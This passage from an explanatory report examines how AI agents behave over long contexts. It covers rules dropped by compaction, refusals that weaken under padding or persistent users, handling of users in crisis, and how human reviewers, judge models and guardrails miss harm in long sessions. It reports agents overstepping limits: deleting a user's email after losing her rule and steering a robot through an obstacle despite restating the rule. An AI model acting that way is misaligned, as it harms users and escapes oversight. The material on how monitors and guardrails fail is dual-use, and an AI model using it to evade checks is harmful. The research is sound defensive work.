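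The kinds of rule also differ. More than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions were product requirements, which summaries nearly always kept, while the inserted rules mostly concerned how the assistant should behave. The 81% figure falls to about 64% for instructions about working methods and limits. Position probably matters too, since the inserted rules came at the start. When Wang and colleagues moved them to the last user message, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 80% of them instead of 36% in the sessions with tools.

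An operator can't assume that either percentage applies to its own agent. To find that agent's rate, the operator would have to force a few compactions and read the summaries.

### Protecting the rules

The obvious remedy is to ask the summariser more firmly. It helps, but much less than keeping the rules out of the summariser's hands.

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the summariser to preserve every rule | Rules kept in chats, Qwen3 30B | 3.3% | 37.6% |
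| Repeat the rule once after compaction | Inbox sessions with a deletion | 30% | 13% |
| Pin the rule | Chen's sessions with a violation | 30% | 0% |
| Extract rules with a second model | Rules kept in chats, average | 1.1% | 90.3% |

The harness pins a rule by storing its exact words outside the history and inserting them again after every compaction. Losses can't build up, because each new context gets the original text rather than a summary of a summary. In Chen's tests, pinning took about 47 tokens and still worked when the relevant rule was pinned among 15 others. It didn't make the agents overcautious either. They completed 99% of permitted requests with the pinned rule, compared with 90% with the rule in the full history.

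Pinning has two limits. First, someone has to put the rule into words that the harness can store, which is easy for a spending limit but hard for an expectation that a user never quite spells out. Second, an operator with hundreds of rules would pin thousands of tokens, and the model would again have to follow a long list.

The harness also has to identify which sentences are rules. Operators can mark their own, but users mention theirs in passing, as Yue did. Wang and colleagues therefore had a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, read each user message and add any lasting rule to a list, which the harness places after the summary. The list included 90% to 95% of the inserted rules, depending on the kind of session. Models with the list followed the rules 93% to 96% of the time, close to the result when the researchers inserted the correct rule themselves. Reading the user's side of a 100,000-token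 history took at most 13 seconds.

Extraction was weakest on rules about actions, such as waiting for approval before sending a message, and missed about one in eight of them. The extractor reads only what the user writes, so it would miss rules in a policy file that the agent opened. The prompt tells the small model to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task, and "don't action until I tell you to" could be read as either one of those or a standing rule. The reported results for the inbox task don't include the extractor.

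A list of rules also needs a way to remove rules that no longer apply. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor only adds new rules and skips duplicates. If the user later writes "go ahead and delete them", the old rule requiring permission stays on the list. The agent may then keep asking for permission it already has, which is a nuisance but better than removing a rule too early.

Users who can't change the harness can still make a rule more likely to survive summarisation. Introducing it as "an important constraint" raised its survival rate from 24% to 38% with gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt. Repeating it in up to ten messages also helped, but repeating it in more than about 30 brought no further gain.

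### Searching earlier windows

A harness can also keep the full history available to the agent. Codex, for example, lets GPT-6 Astra search its earlier context windows. In the nearest published test, Salle and colleagues saved the whole history to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. On the research papers, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't measure whether saving the history kept rules from being lost.

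Searching works better for recovering facts than rules. An agent that needs a file name can tell that it is missing and look for it, but an agent that has lost the rule "delete nothing until I confirm" has no sign that anything is missing, because the task makes sense without it. Notes have the same weakness if the agent has to decide when to open them, so they protect a rule more reliably if the harness loads them after every compaction, which amounts to pinning.

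## Refusals and safe conduct in long contexts

Some safe behaviour comes from training and needs no rule in the prompt. For example, a model should refuse to help with fraud, and if a user mentions suicidal thoughts, it should respond with care and point to human help. Chen's experiment suggested that such norms mostly survive compaction, because they are in the model's weights. But every answer also depends on the text in the window, so a long history can still change how safely a model behaves.

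### Why length might matter

In safety training, developers usually give a model feedback on single responses to single harmful prompts, as Salmani and Lewis (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. The model may therefore have had little training in refusing harmful requests on turn 80 of a conversation.

A model may also imitate examples in a long history. If it has already partly complied with a harmful request, its answer remains in the prompt, and it may continue the pattern. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that prompts containing many examples of compliance with harmful requests could weaken a model's refusals, an attack they called many-shot jailbreaking. OpenAI acknowledged a wider problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions and that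 parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as the conversation grows.

Finally, risk can build up over messages that would each seem harmless alone. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a model starts from that figure, and each of a user's messages is twice as likely to come from someone at risk as from someone who isn't. If the messages are independent pieces of evidence, then after *k* of them

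$$\text{odds of risk} = \frac{0.0015}{0.9985} \times 2^k$$

One such message raises the probability to only 0.3%, but ten raise it to 61%. A model that evaluates each message separately will never detect a cause for concern. A model that evaluates them together will also miss it if its harness has dropped the first seven, because the last three raise the probability to only 1.2%.

### Padding a harmful task

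The simplest way to test the effect of length is to pad a harmful request with irrelevant text. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Refusals Fail*, using AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, such as fraud or disinformation, that agents carry out with simulated tools. They used the easiest version of its 44 tasks, with detailed steps and a hint about which tool to call first, so that the models could do the tasks when there was no padding. They also ran harmless counterparts of the tasks to measure the models' ability.

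The padding ran from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and was either random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia text on a related topic, or descriptions of other tasks. It came before or after the task description. These are the main results for random tokens placed after the task:

| Model | Window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M | Rose from about 5% to 40% at 200K | Fell from 80% to 40% |
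| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | Fell from about 80% by at least half at 200K | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | Fell slightly, then rose near the window's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400K | Stayed very high up to 150K | Stable up to 10K, not tested further |

Refusal rates therefore moved in both directions. The size of Grok's drop is uncertain, because Hadeliya and colleagues put its final refusal rate at about 10% in their abstract but describe it as half the original rate in their results. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from 5% to 40%, or from two to about 18 of the 44 tasks, although the researchers repeated each test at least three times.

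In the two models compared, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, the ability to do the harmful tasks declined more slowly when the padding came before the task than after it, probably because the instructions were then closer to the point where the model had to act on them. Padding before the task is also more like a chat in which a harmful request follows a long history, while padding after it is more like a long agent job in which tool results accumulate after the instructions. Real tool results, however, aren't random tokens.

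The content of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano did best at the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction and worst when it was other tasks. Similarly, in Gamage's experiment, extra text that looked relevant to the task interfered more than neutral text.

### A failed task is not a refusal

If an agent doesn't complete a harmful task, it may have refused, or it may have tried and failed. Let *r* be the share of harmful tasks it refuses and *a* its success rate on those it attempts. Then

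$$P(\text{harmful task completed}) = (1 - r)\,a$$

If the score on harmless tasks is a fair estimate of *a*, GPT-4.1-nano should complete 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of harmful tasks without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 24% with 200,000 tokens of padding. This roughly threefold fall matches what the researchers measured, and more of it comes from the loss of ability than from the extra refusals. At 800,000 tokens, the model refused less often than at 200,000, but its ability had fallen further.

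Grok refused far less often with long padding, but it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so it could also do less harm in this test. A newer model that keeps its ability at 200,000 tokens but refuses half as often would be more dangerous. If a test of a weak model counts only completed harmful tasks, it won't show the change in refusals.

A higher refusal rate doesn't prove better safety judgement. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some refusals, and Grok sometimes refused harmless tasks. A model confused by 200,000 random tokens may decline because it can't tell what the task is. The companies hosting the models may also have applied their own filters.

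Some refusals came only after the agent had called at least one tool. These were a small share of all refusals, but the share grew with context length, for Grok in particular. An agent that refuses at its third step may already have gathered information for the harmful task, so the timing of refusals matters as well as their rate.

Harmful requests can also be spread through a long text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 models on such requests, with up to 64,000 tokens of context. The final question is neutral, and the harmful aim becomes clear only if the model connects fragments from different parts of the text. A model that is bad at using long inputs may therefore look safe because it fails to connect them.

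Tests can also miss problems that appear only in long autonomous jobs. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, and later restored access under monitoring. The case alone doesn't show that the model's safety training weakened with length, because a long job also gives a model more chances to misbehave.

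### A persistent user

Padding lengthens the context but does not press the model to comply. Salmani and Lewis studied what happens when a user keeps pursuing a harmful aim. They gave three open models two opening requests each, one for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and continued the conversation. A separate model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every response as safe or unsafe.

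The researchers counted depth in messages, starting from zero with the opening request, so a conversation of depth 11 contains six responses from the tested model and one of depth 101 contains 51. In the short conversations, they generated two alternatives at every turn and followed all of them, which produced 2,048 paths. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. In the long conversations, they followed 2,500 unbranched paths for each model and request.

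| Model and request (% of responses judged safe) | First response | Sixth (depth 11) | 51st (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

In the example the researchers plot turn by turn, Llama's responses to the medical request fall from almost entirely safe to roughly 45% safe by depth 11. That is one run of one combination, but the averages over ten runs are similar, from 38% to 61%.

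Most of the decline happens early. Averaged over the six rows, the safe share falls by 47 points between the first response and the sixth, and by 19 more over the next 45 responses. If a message averages 300 tokens, the conversation is about 3,600 tokens long at depth 11. That is a tiny part of a modern context window, so a lack of space can't explain the early decline.

The low figures at depth 101 don't mean that the models first responded unsafely at that depth either. The conversations continued after the first unsafe response, so many of them may have been unsafe since the third or fourth response.

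Salmani and Lewis looked for evidence on whether the conversation history itself was making the responses worse. As the conversations went on, Llama Guard rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the tested model's responses kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the responses should have improved. This fits the idea that earlier concessions encourage further ones. But a message can look harmless to a classifier and still pursue the harmful aim indirectly, so they caution that they haven't shown accumulated context to be the sole cause. The number of turns, the user's persistence and the model's own earlier answers also all grew together.

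The judge reads the whole hostile conversation, which may make it quicker to label a borderline response unsafe, and nobody compared its labels with human ones. It may also label accurate medical information unsafe because a professional should have given it. The experiment tested only three small models on two requests. It shows that a model can behave well on the first turn and stop doing so within a few more, but it doesn't show how often this happens with leading models.

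### People in distress

The users in these experiments want harmful output, whereas a person in distress may want comfort and may not be trying to get around any safeguard. Conversations with people in distress can also run for months.

In an August 2025 statement mainly about users in crisis, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long time might eventually give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not publish failure rates.

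The post appeared on the day that Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, but it gradually became his confidant, isolated him from the people close to him and validated his plans. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, but the company never stopped the conversations.

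OpenAI denies responsibility and argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint included selective parts of his chats that need more context. The family's lawyer called the company's court filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to act, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). By December 2026, this was one of several such lawsuits, and it was still unclear whether the law can hold the developer responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

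We can't tell from the case whether conversation length weakens safeguards. The Raines blame deliberate design choices rather than a fault that appears in long chats. If the flags existed as they allege, the evidence of risk had been collected but there was no response to it, and a bigger context window wouldn't have produced one.

### OpenAI's changes since 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement whether the figure is a percentage of responses or of whole conversations. If it is a percentage of responses, and failures are independent, then at 95% reliability a conversation with 20 difficult moments would have no failures about 36% of the time. The clinicians who rated the company's models agreed with one another in 71%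 to 77% of cases, so what counts as a good response is also partly a matter of opinion.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to deal with risk that builds up. The company trained ChatGPT to interpret requests in light of earlier warning signs, so that it can refuse details it would normally give. A separate model also writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can then consider these signs in a new conversation, when the earlier messages would otherwise be missing from its context window. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

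OpenAI reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could matter a lot because the later conversation may not contain the original messages needed to correct it. A false alarm in a summary might make ChatGPT too cautious with a user who wasn't at risk, and a missed sign of risk would leave it with no more information than before.

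### Independent tests

Independent tests of newer chatbots have also had mixed results. In September 2026, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 public chatbots from eight companies. In each one, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined the suggestion to seek help. The chatbots referred the user to outside help in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply.

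After the first reply, the chatbots differed widely. On average, one kept recommending help through almost ten refusals, while another stopped almost as soon as the user first declined. A test that ended after the first reply would have rated nearly all of these chatbots the same. For all five chatbots tested in both an older and a newer version, the newer version persisted less. Persistence isn't always better, since someone who hears the same advice ten times may stop talking.

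*DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one step the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of these responses offered some way to get help. Since the models missed these steps despite understanding the situation, they didn't lack context, and length is probably not the main problem here.

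Indirect disclosure is harder for models to handle. In *TherapyProbe* (2026), three chatbots passed direct crisis tests, but each failed in some conversations where a simulated user revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. All six models in a follow-up test failed in the same way. The worked example above involves the same kind of risk, which no single message is enough to reveal.

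The most direct evidence on long histories comes from *DelusionEval* (2026), which uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals while using chatbots. Giving the tested models more context raised the rates of several behaviours linked to delusions. Real conversations are more convincing evidence than prompts lengthened with filler text. However, longer excerpts also contain more statements of the delusional belief and more chatbot replies to imitate, so length alone may not explain the increase.

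### Separating length from everything else

In real use, conversations that are longer in tokens usually also have more turns, contain more disturbing content and put the model under more pressure. More turns give the model more chances to respond unsafely. If a model has a constant 0.1% chance of an unsafe response at each turn, 0.5% of conversations with five responses will contain at least one, as will 18% of those with 200, even though its safety training hasn't weakened. To show that it has weakened, a tester has to compare the rate of unsafe responses per turn early and late in a conversation.

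Some studies are designed to isolate one of these factors. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) keeps every conversation at 16 turns and uses the same messages of distress with and without a delusional belief, so it can isolate the belief's effect. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) varies conversation length, but it measures the accuracy of true-or-false answers rather than safety. By contrast, the simulated patients in *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) increase the pressure on the chatbot over up to 20 turns, so the pressure or the turn count could cause a later failure.

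| Study | What changes | Can it isolate length? |
|---|---|---|
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Amount, type and position of padding, each compared separately | Yes, in tokens |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | Length, and whether the harmful aim is stated or must be inferred | Yes, in tokens |
| Salmani and Lewis | Turns, tokens, pressure and earlier answers together | No |
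| *The Slow Drift of Support* | Turns and pressure together | No |
| *DelusionEval* | Amount of real history, and its content with it | Only in part |
| *Lost in Delusion* | Delusional content, with turns fixed | No, it isolates content |
| *Is Length Really A Liability?* | Length and structure of the conversation | Yes, but not for safety |

Context length alone therefore doesn't consistently make models less safe. When Hadeliya and colleagues changed only the padding, refusals rose for one model and fell for another. Safe conduct declines consistently when a user persists and the model's own concessions accumulate, and most of that decline came within six responses. A developer could catch much of this decline with short tests in which the simulated user doesn't accept the first refusal.

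Longer tests are still needed for users whose risk becomes apparent only gradually. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) offers one way to run them without exposing anyone to harm. Its simulations draw on long chat histories donated by 22 users, with an artificial crisis inserted halfway through. Testers can therefore choose the crisis and its timing while keeping the surrounding history realistic.

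To find the cause of a decline, researchers could take long conversations in which a model ended up giving unsafe responses and rerun them with one thing changed:

| Change to the history | Likely cause if safe responses recover |
|---|---|
| Replace the model's earlier concessions with refusals of equal length | Imitation of its own answers |
| Replace the user's repeated requests with neutral messages | Pressure |
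| Put the same text into a single message | The number of turns |
| Remove neutral passages and leave the rest | The number of tokens |

More than one change might help, since the causes can reinforce each other. Salmani and Lewis call for more experiments of this kind and suggest replacing the simulated users with human ones.

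## Oversight of long sessions

To judge whether an agent behaved well over a long session, a human or model overseer needs the full record of what the agent did, the rules that applied at each step, and the capacity to read it all. By Google's conversion, a million tokens of English is 600,000 to 800,000 words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute 40 to 53 hours to read.

### The record and the rules

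Suppose a support agent should check a customer's identity before issuing a refund. It can write the same reply whether or not it does the check, so an overseer who sees only the reply can't tell whether the check happened.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how well a judge model detects faults in runs on a simulated support desk. When a 14-billion-parameter model saw only the request and the final reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the fault-free versions of those runs just as often, because it received exactly the same text and could not tell them apart. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those kinds and none of 100 clean runs.

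The rules can change during a session. If a user writes "delete nothing until I confirm" at turn 2 and approves the deletion of one folder at turn 60, whether a deletion at turn 61 is allowed depends on the folder. A reviewer who sees only the last 20 messages may see the approval but not the rule, or may see neither.

When a session's history is shortened, an automated overseer that reads it can lose the same rules as the agent. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the coding agent works without asking permission for each action, and a separate classifier blocks risky ones. If the user writes "don't push until I review", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code. But Anthropic warns in *Configure auto mode* that compaction can remove that message, after which the classifier may no longer enforce the boundary.

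### Human reviewers

The older approach is to ask the user to approve each command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but a rate this high suggests that many users approve them without reading them.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

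The company ran this study on its own product before making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. The comparison doesn't include harmless commands that the classifier would have blocked.

People pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. An operator could therefore ask for approval of a plan and of any irreversible step, and let software handle the rest. Auto mode, however, goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Long sessions are more likely to reach the limit of 20, and users may be least attentive in them.

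### Models that review agents

Human review of runs with hundreds of steps is expensive, so many researchers use model judges instead, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes. These judges also perform worse on longer runs. The method in *DeFA* (2026) found the exact step where a run went wrong in 52.7% of cases overall, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), competing methods scored 35–50% on short runs but below 15% on long ones, where the paper's own method scored just over 20%.

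Part of this decline occurs because longer runs have more steps to choose from. A random guess finds the right step 10% of the time in a ten-step run and 1% in a 100-step run. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) avoids this problem by also scoring the label that a judge gives each step. On the longest quarter of runs, that score fell by 4 to 13 points, while accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points.

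*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two runs, so guessing would be right half the time at any length. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. They often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a run, after many successful, harmless turns.

### Guardrail models and long inputs

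Operators also use guardrail models, which label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. These are usually small models trained on short texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested how well these models detect harmful text inside a long input. They placed short texts with known labels among Wikipedia passages to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. The longest inputs were therefore around 41,000 to 55,000 tokens.

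There were 15 guardrails, counting two models twice because they had both a strict and a loose setting. The table shows the share of unsafe inputs that six of them caught.

| Guardrail (% of unsafe inputs caught) | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
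| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard are almost equally good on short inputs, so an operator who tested them only on short inputs would have no reason to prefer either. On long inputs, most of the 15 guardrails fail by labelling nearly everything safe. Across all 15, detection of unsafe inputs fell by 50 points on average, while the share of safe inputs labelled safe barely changed.

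At the greatest length, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs also didn't follow the required format, and Chen and colleagues counted those as errors. Software could at least detect a malformed label and send the input to another check.

The decline also appeared with filler more realistic than Wikipedia text. For six guardrails, detection fell from 69% to 27% when the filler was real chatbot conversations and from 84% to 49% when it was computer code.

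### Dilution or length

As an input gets longer, the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of it. To separate these two changes, Chen and colleagues ran a control test in which they lengthened the input as before but filled it entirely with repeated copies of the harmful text.

As inputs grew longer, average detection across the 13 models fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with harmless filler and from 85.4% to 67.5% with repeated harmful text. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution causes most of the drop. Measurements inside six of the models support this. From the shortest to the longest inputs, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell three- to fivefold, and the models' preference for the label "unsafe" fell with it. Detection on long inputs rose from 48% to 70% when the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage, and fell to 24% when they kept an equal amount of random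 filler instead.

However, a guardrail that read only the first and last pages would still pass the control, because those pages would be harmful too. In the main test, guardrails caught harmful passages more often at the start or end of the input than in the middle, and for prompts the gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. Some of the apparent effect of dilution in this comparison may therefore be a failure to use the middle of a long text.

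### Checking in pieces

If the harmful passage is too small a part of the input, the operator can cut the input into pieces and check each one separately. The input counts as unsafe if any piece does. Each piece then brings its own risk of a false alarm. If a guardrail wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability *f*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* pieces is

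$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a guardrail checks an input in 32 pieces and has a false-alarm rate of 1% per piece, the chance that it wrongly flags a harmless input is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%. To keep the rate for the whole input at 1%, the guardrail could wrongly flag only about one harmless piece in 3,200.

The false-alarm rate matters because most sessions are harmless. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 sessions contain real harm and the guardrail catches nine of them. At a false-alarm rate of 27% per session, reviewers would have about 2,700 false alarms, or 300 for every real case caught. At 1%, they would have about 11 for every real case caught.

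Chen and colleagues tried pieces of 64 to 512 words. With inputs of 32,768 words, the guardrails flagged 35% of safe inputs split into 64 pieces of 512 words, and 75% of those split into 512 pieces of 64 words. The researchers had already removed any filler that guardrails flagged as unsafe, so ordinary text might be flagged even more often.

The proposed remedy first runs the guardrail on the whole input. If the guardrail finds nothing, the software checks the input again in pieces, using the piece size that worked best in earlier tests for that guardrail and input length. The figures are averages for six guardrails on the main test, and F1 here reflects both missed harm and false alarms.

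| Method | F1, all lengths | Safe inputs flagged | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input only | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1× |
| Whole input, then pieces | 82.0 | 29.4% | 2.9× |
| Whole input, then sharper attention | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.8× |

The alternative in the last row makes a few attention heads put even more weight on the tokens they already weight most. It uses fewer resources and raises fewer false alarms, but the operator needs access to the guardrail's internals.

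Checking inputs in pieces raised the F1 score from 40.2 to 79.4 at the longest length tested. It also raised detection of many-shot jailbreaks from 74% to 100%. PolyGuard, which already handled long inputs well, did not improve on average across five tests.

### Harm spread over many steps

Checking a long session in pieces can miss harm that is spread across several steps, because each step can look normal by itself. For example, an agent might read a customer list at step 40, compress it with other files at step 90 and upload the archive to a public site at step 300.

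Overlapping the pieces helps only with passages that a cut would otherwise split, so steps 40 and 300 still end up in different pieces. A session of 32,000 words makes 32 pieces of 1,000 words each, or 63 if each piece shares 500 words with the next. With that overlap, the guardrail has to process almost twice as much text, and the chance of a false alarm rises to as much as 47%.

A summary lets a person review the whole session in minutes. But the model that writes it may leave out a detail such as a customer list because it didn't seem important at the time, which is also why compaction drops rules. Linking each sentence to the steps it describes would let the reviewer check what the summary includes, but wouldn't reveal what it omits.

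A monitor can also keep a short memory that it updates after every step. This requires only one pass through the record, but the monitor has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such a monitor, MAGE, with their own design. As inputs grew, MAGE's safety rate on a test of long conversations fell from 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%.

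TRACE reads the entire record and compresses it into 16 vectors that point to signs of risk. A second model then judges the full record with these vectors as a guide. Hong and colleagues give it the full record because compression loses detail. But people can't read the vectors, and the judgement comes after the whole run, too late to stop the upload. An ordinary list, such as one of every confidential file the session has opened, may work better for events that software can recognise exactly.

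Another approach is to recheck the whole conversation after every turn, as in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). The monitors kept false alarms within a set limit, but how much harm they caught varied greatly with the underlying model. They caught much more when that model had been trained to spot harm in unfinished text. For 100 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the monitor would read about 5 million tokens, compared with 100,000 if it read each turn once, although caching would reduce the computation.

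According to Anthropic, Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the commands Claude runs, but not their output. Leaving out the output means less irrelevant text to dilute the evidence, which may be one reason the classifier's detection rate didn't fall in longer sessions. But if a command's output shows that a repository is public, the classifier won't receive that information and may treat a harmful public upload as a private one.

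### Tests at the length of real use

Safety tests before release tend to be much shorter than the jobs that agents later do. According to *SafePred* (2026), existing benchmarks for computer-using agents mostly test whether a single action breaks a policy, and rarely include harm that is delayed or builds up.

Repeating a test that is too short to trigger compaction won't reveal the failures compaction causes. If the harness compacts the history only at 900,000 tokens, a developer could run a 100,000-token test 10,000 times without seeing one. Summer Yue likewise saw no warning in her test inbox.

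A test at deployment length would use the same harness, tools and compaction settings as the product, and run through several compactions. The tester would state one rule early, change or withdraw another midway, and give the model a chance to break each one late in the session. The tester should also create the same chances early in other sessions and in fresh ones, to tell whether session length made the difference. Guardrails and human reviewers also need testing on records of that length, with known violations placed at different points.

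Such tests are expensive. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the 164 tool calls in the earlier worked budget would cost about $160 per session for input alone, even if nearly all of it were cached. Running 300 sessions would cost nearly $50,000, and if none failed, the developer could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1%. The developer could spend less by saving a session's state just before a critical point and rerunning only the last part many times, though the reruns would all share the same history.

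### Records of a shortened history

The harness can shorten the history in the model's window and still keep the original by first writing every message, command and output to a file, as Salle and colleagues did in their experiments.

OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can leave out why an earlier fix failed or how a component behaves. Codex therefore lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next, so that these details don't go through repeated summaries. It also makes earlier windows searchable. OpenAI presents both features as aids to the model's work, not as audit tools.

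An auditor would also need the text of every summary, the point at which it replaced the history, and the exact prompt the model received before each important action. The auditor could then determine whether Yue's agent still had the rule in its window when it deleted her email. A full log may contain passwords and private messages, so operators also have to decide who may read it and when to delete it.

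### Enforcing a rule outside the prompt

Reviewing a record afterwards can't restore deleted files. For a rule that has to hold, many engineers would therefore put a check in the software that carries out the agent's actions. The argument has five premises:

1. Breaking the rule even once would do serious harm.
2. A rule that exists only in the prompt will sometimes fail.
3. Software can recognise every action that would break the rule before it takes effect.
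4. The agent can't reach the same result by a route that avoids the check.
5. The check blocks few enough legitimate actions to be worth having.

The first premise is true of deleting a production database but not of using bullet points. The experiments on neglected and deleted rules strongly support the second premise, and a recent robot study also supports it.

In *SAFEHARNESS*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra control a robot arm by writing programs. In each of 32 simulated tasks, the prompt told the agent to move an object without touching an obstacle. The agents often restated this rule in their reasoning and then planned a path straight through the obstacle.

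In the researchers' harness, separate software marks the target and the obstacle as boxes on the camera image. The agent proposes a route, and a program outside the language model rejects it if the gripper would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The agent must then plan again. The program repeats the check before each movement and stores the obstacle's position outside the context window, so the length of the conversation doesn't affect the check. When the obstacle is next to the target, another part of the harness chooses which side to grasp the target from.

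| Episodes (%) | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.8 | 56.2 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.5 with SafeHarness | 86.9 | 78.8 | 73.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.4 | 50.0 | 18.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra with SafeHarness | 91.9 | 81.2 | 78.1 |

Astra is the newer model, but without the harness it collided more often than GPT-5.5. Waiting for better models is therefore not a reliable way to get a rule in the prompt followed.

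It is less clear that length caused the collisions. Xu and colleagues point out that the context grows to tens of thousands of tokens while the rule stays near the start, but they didn't vary the length. Their analysis suggests another cause. The agents reused movements learned in scenes without obstacles, and were least careful when such a movement fitted the task. The harness helps with planning as well as enforcing the rule, so the gains can't all come from enforcement.

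Collisions still occurred in 8.1% of Astra's episodes with the harness. Its check relies on approximate measurements and tests only for contact with the marked obstacle. This is a problem for the third premise because a check outside the prompt, while no longer dependent on the model's memory, still depends on how well the software represents the situation.

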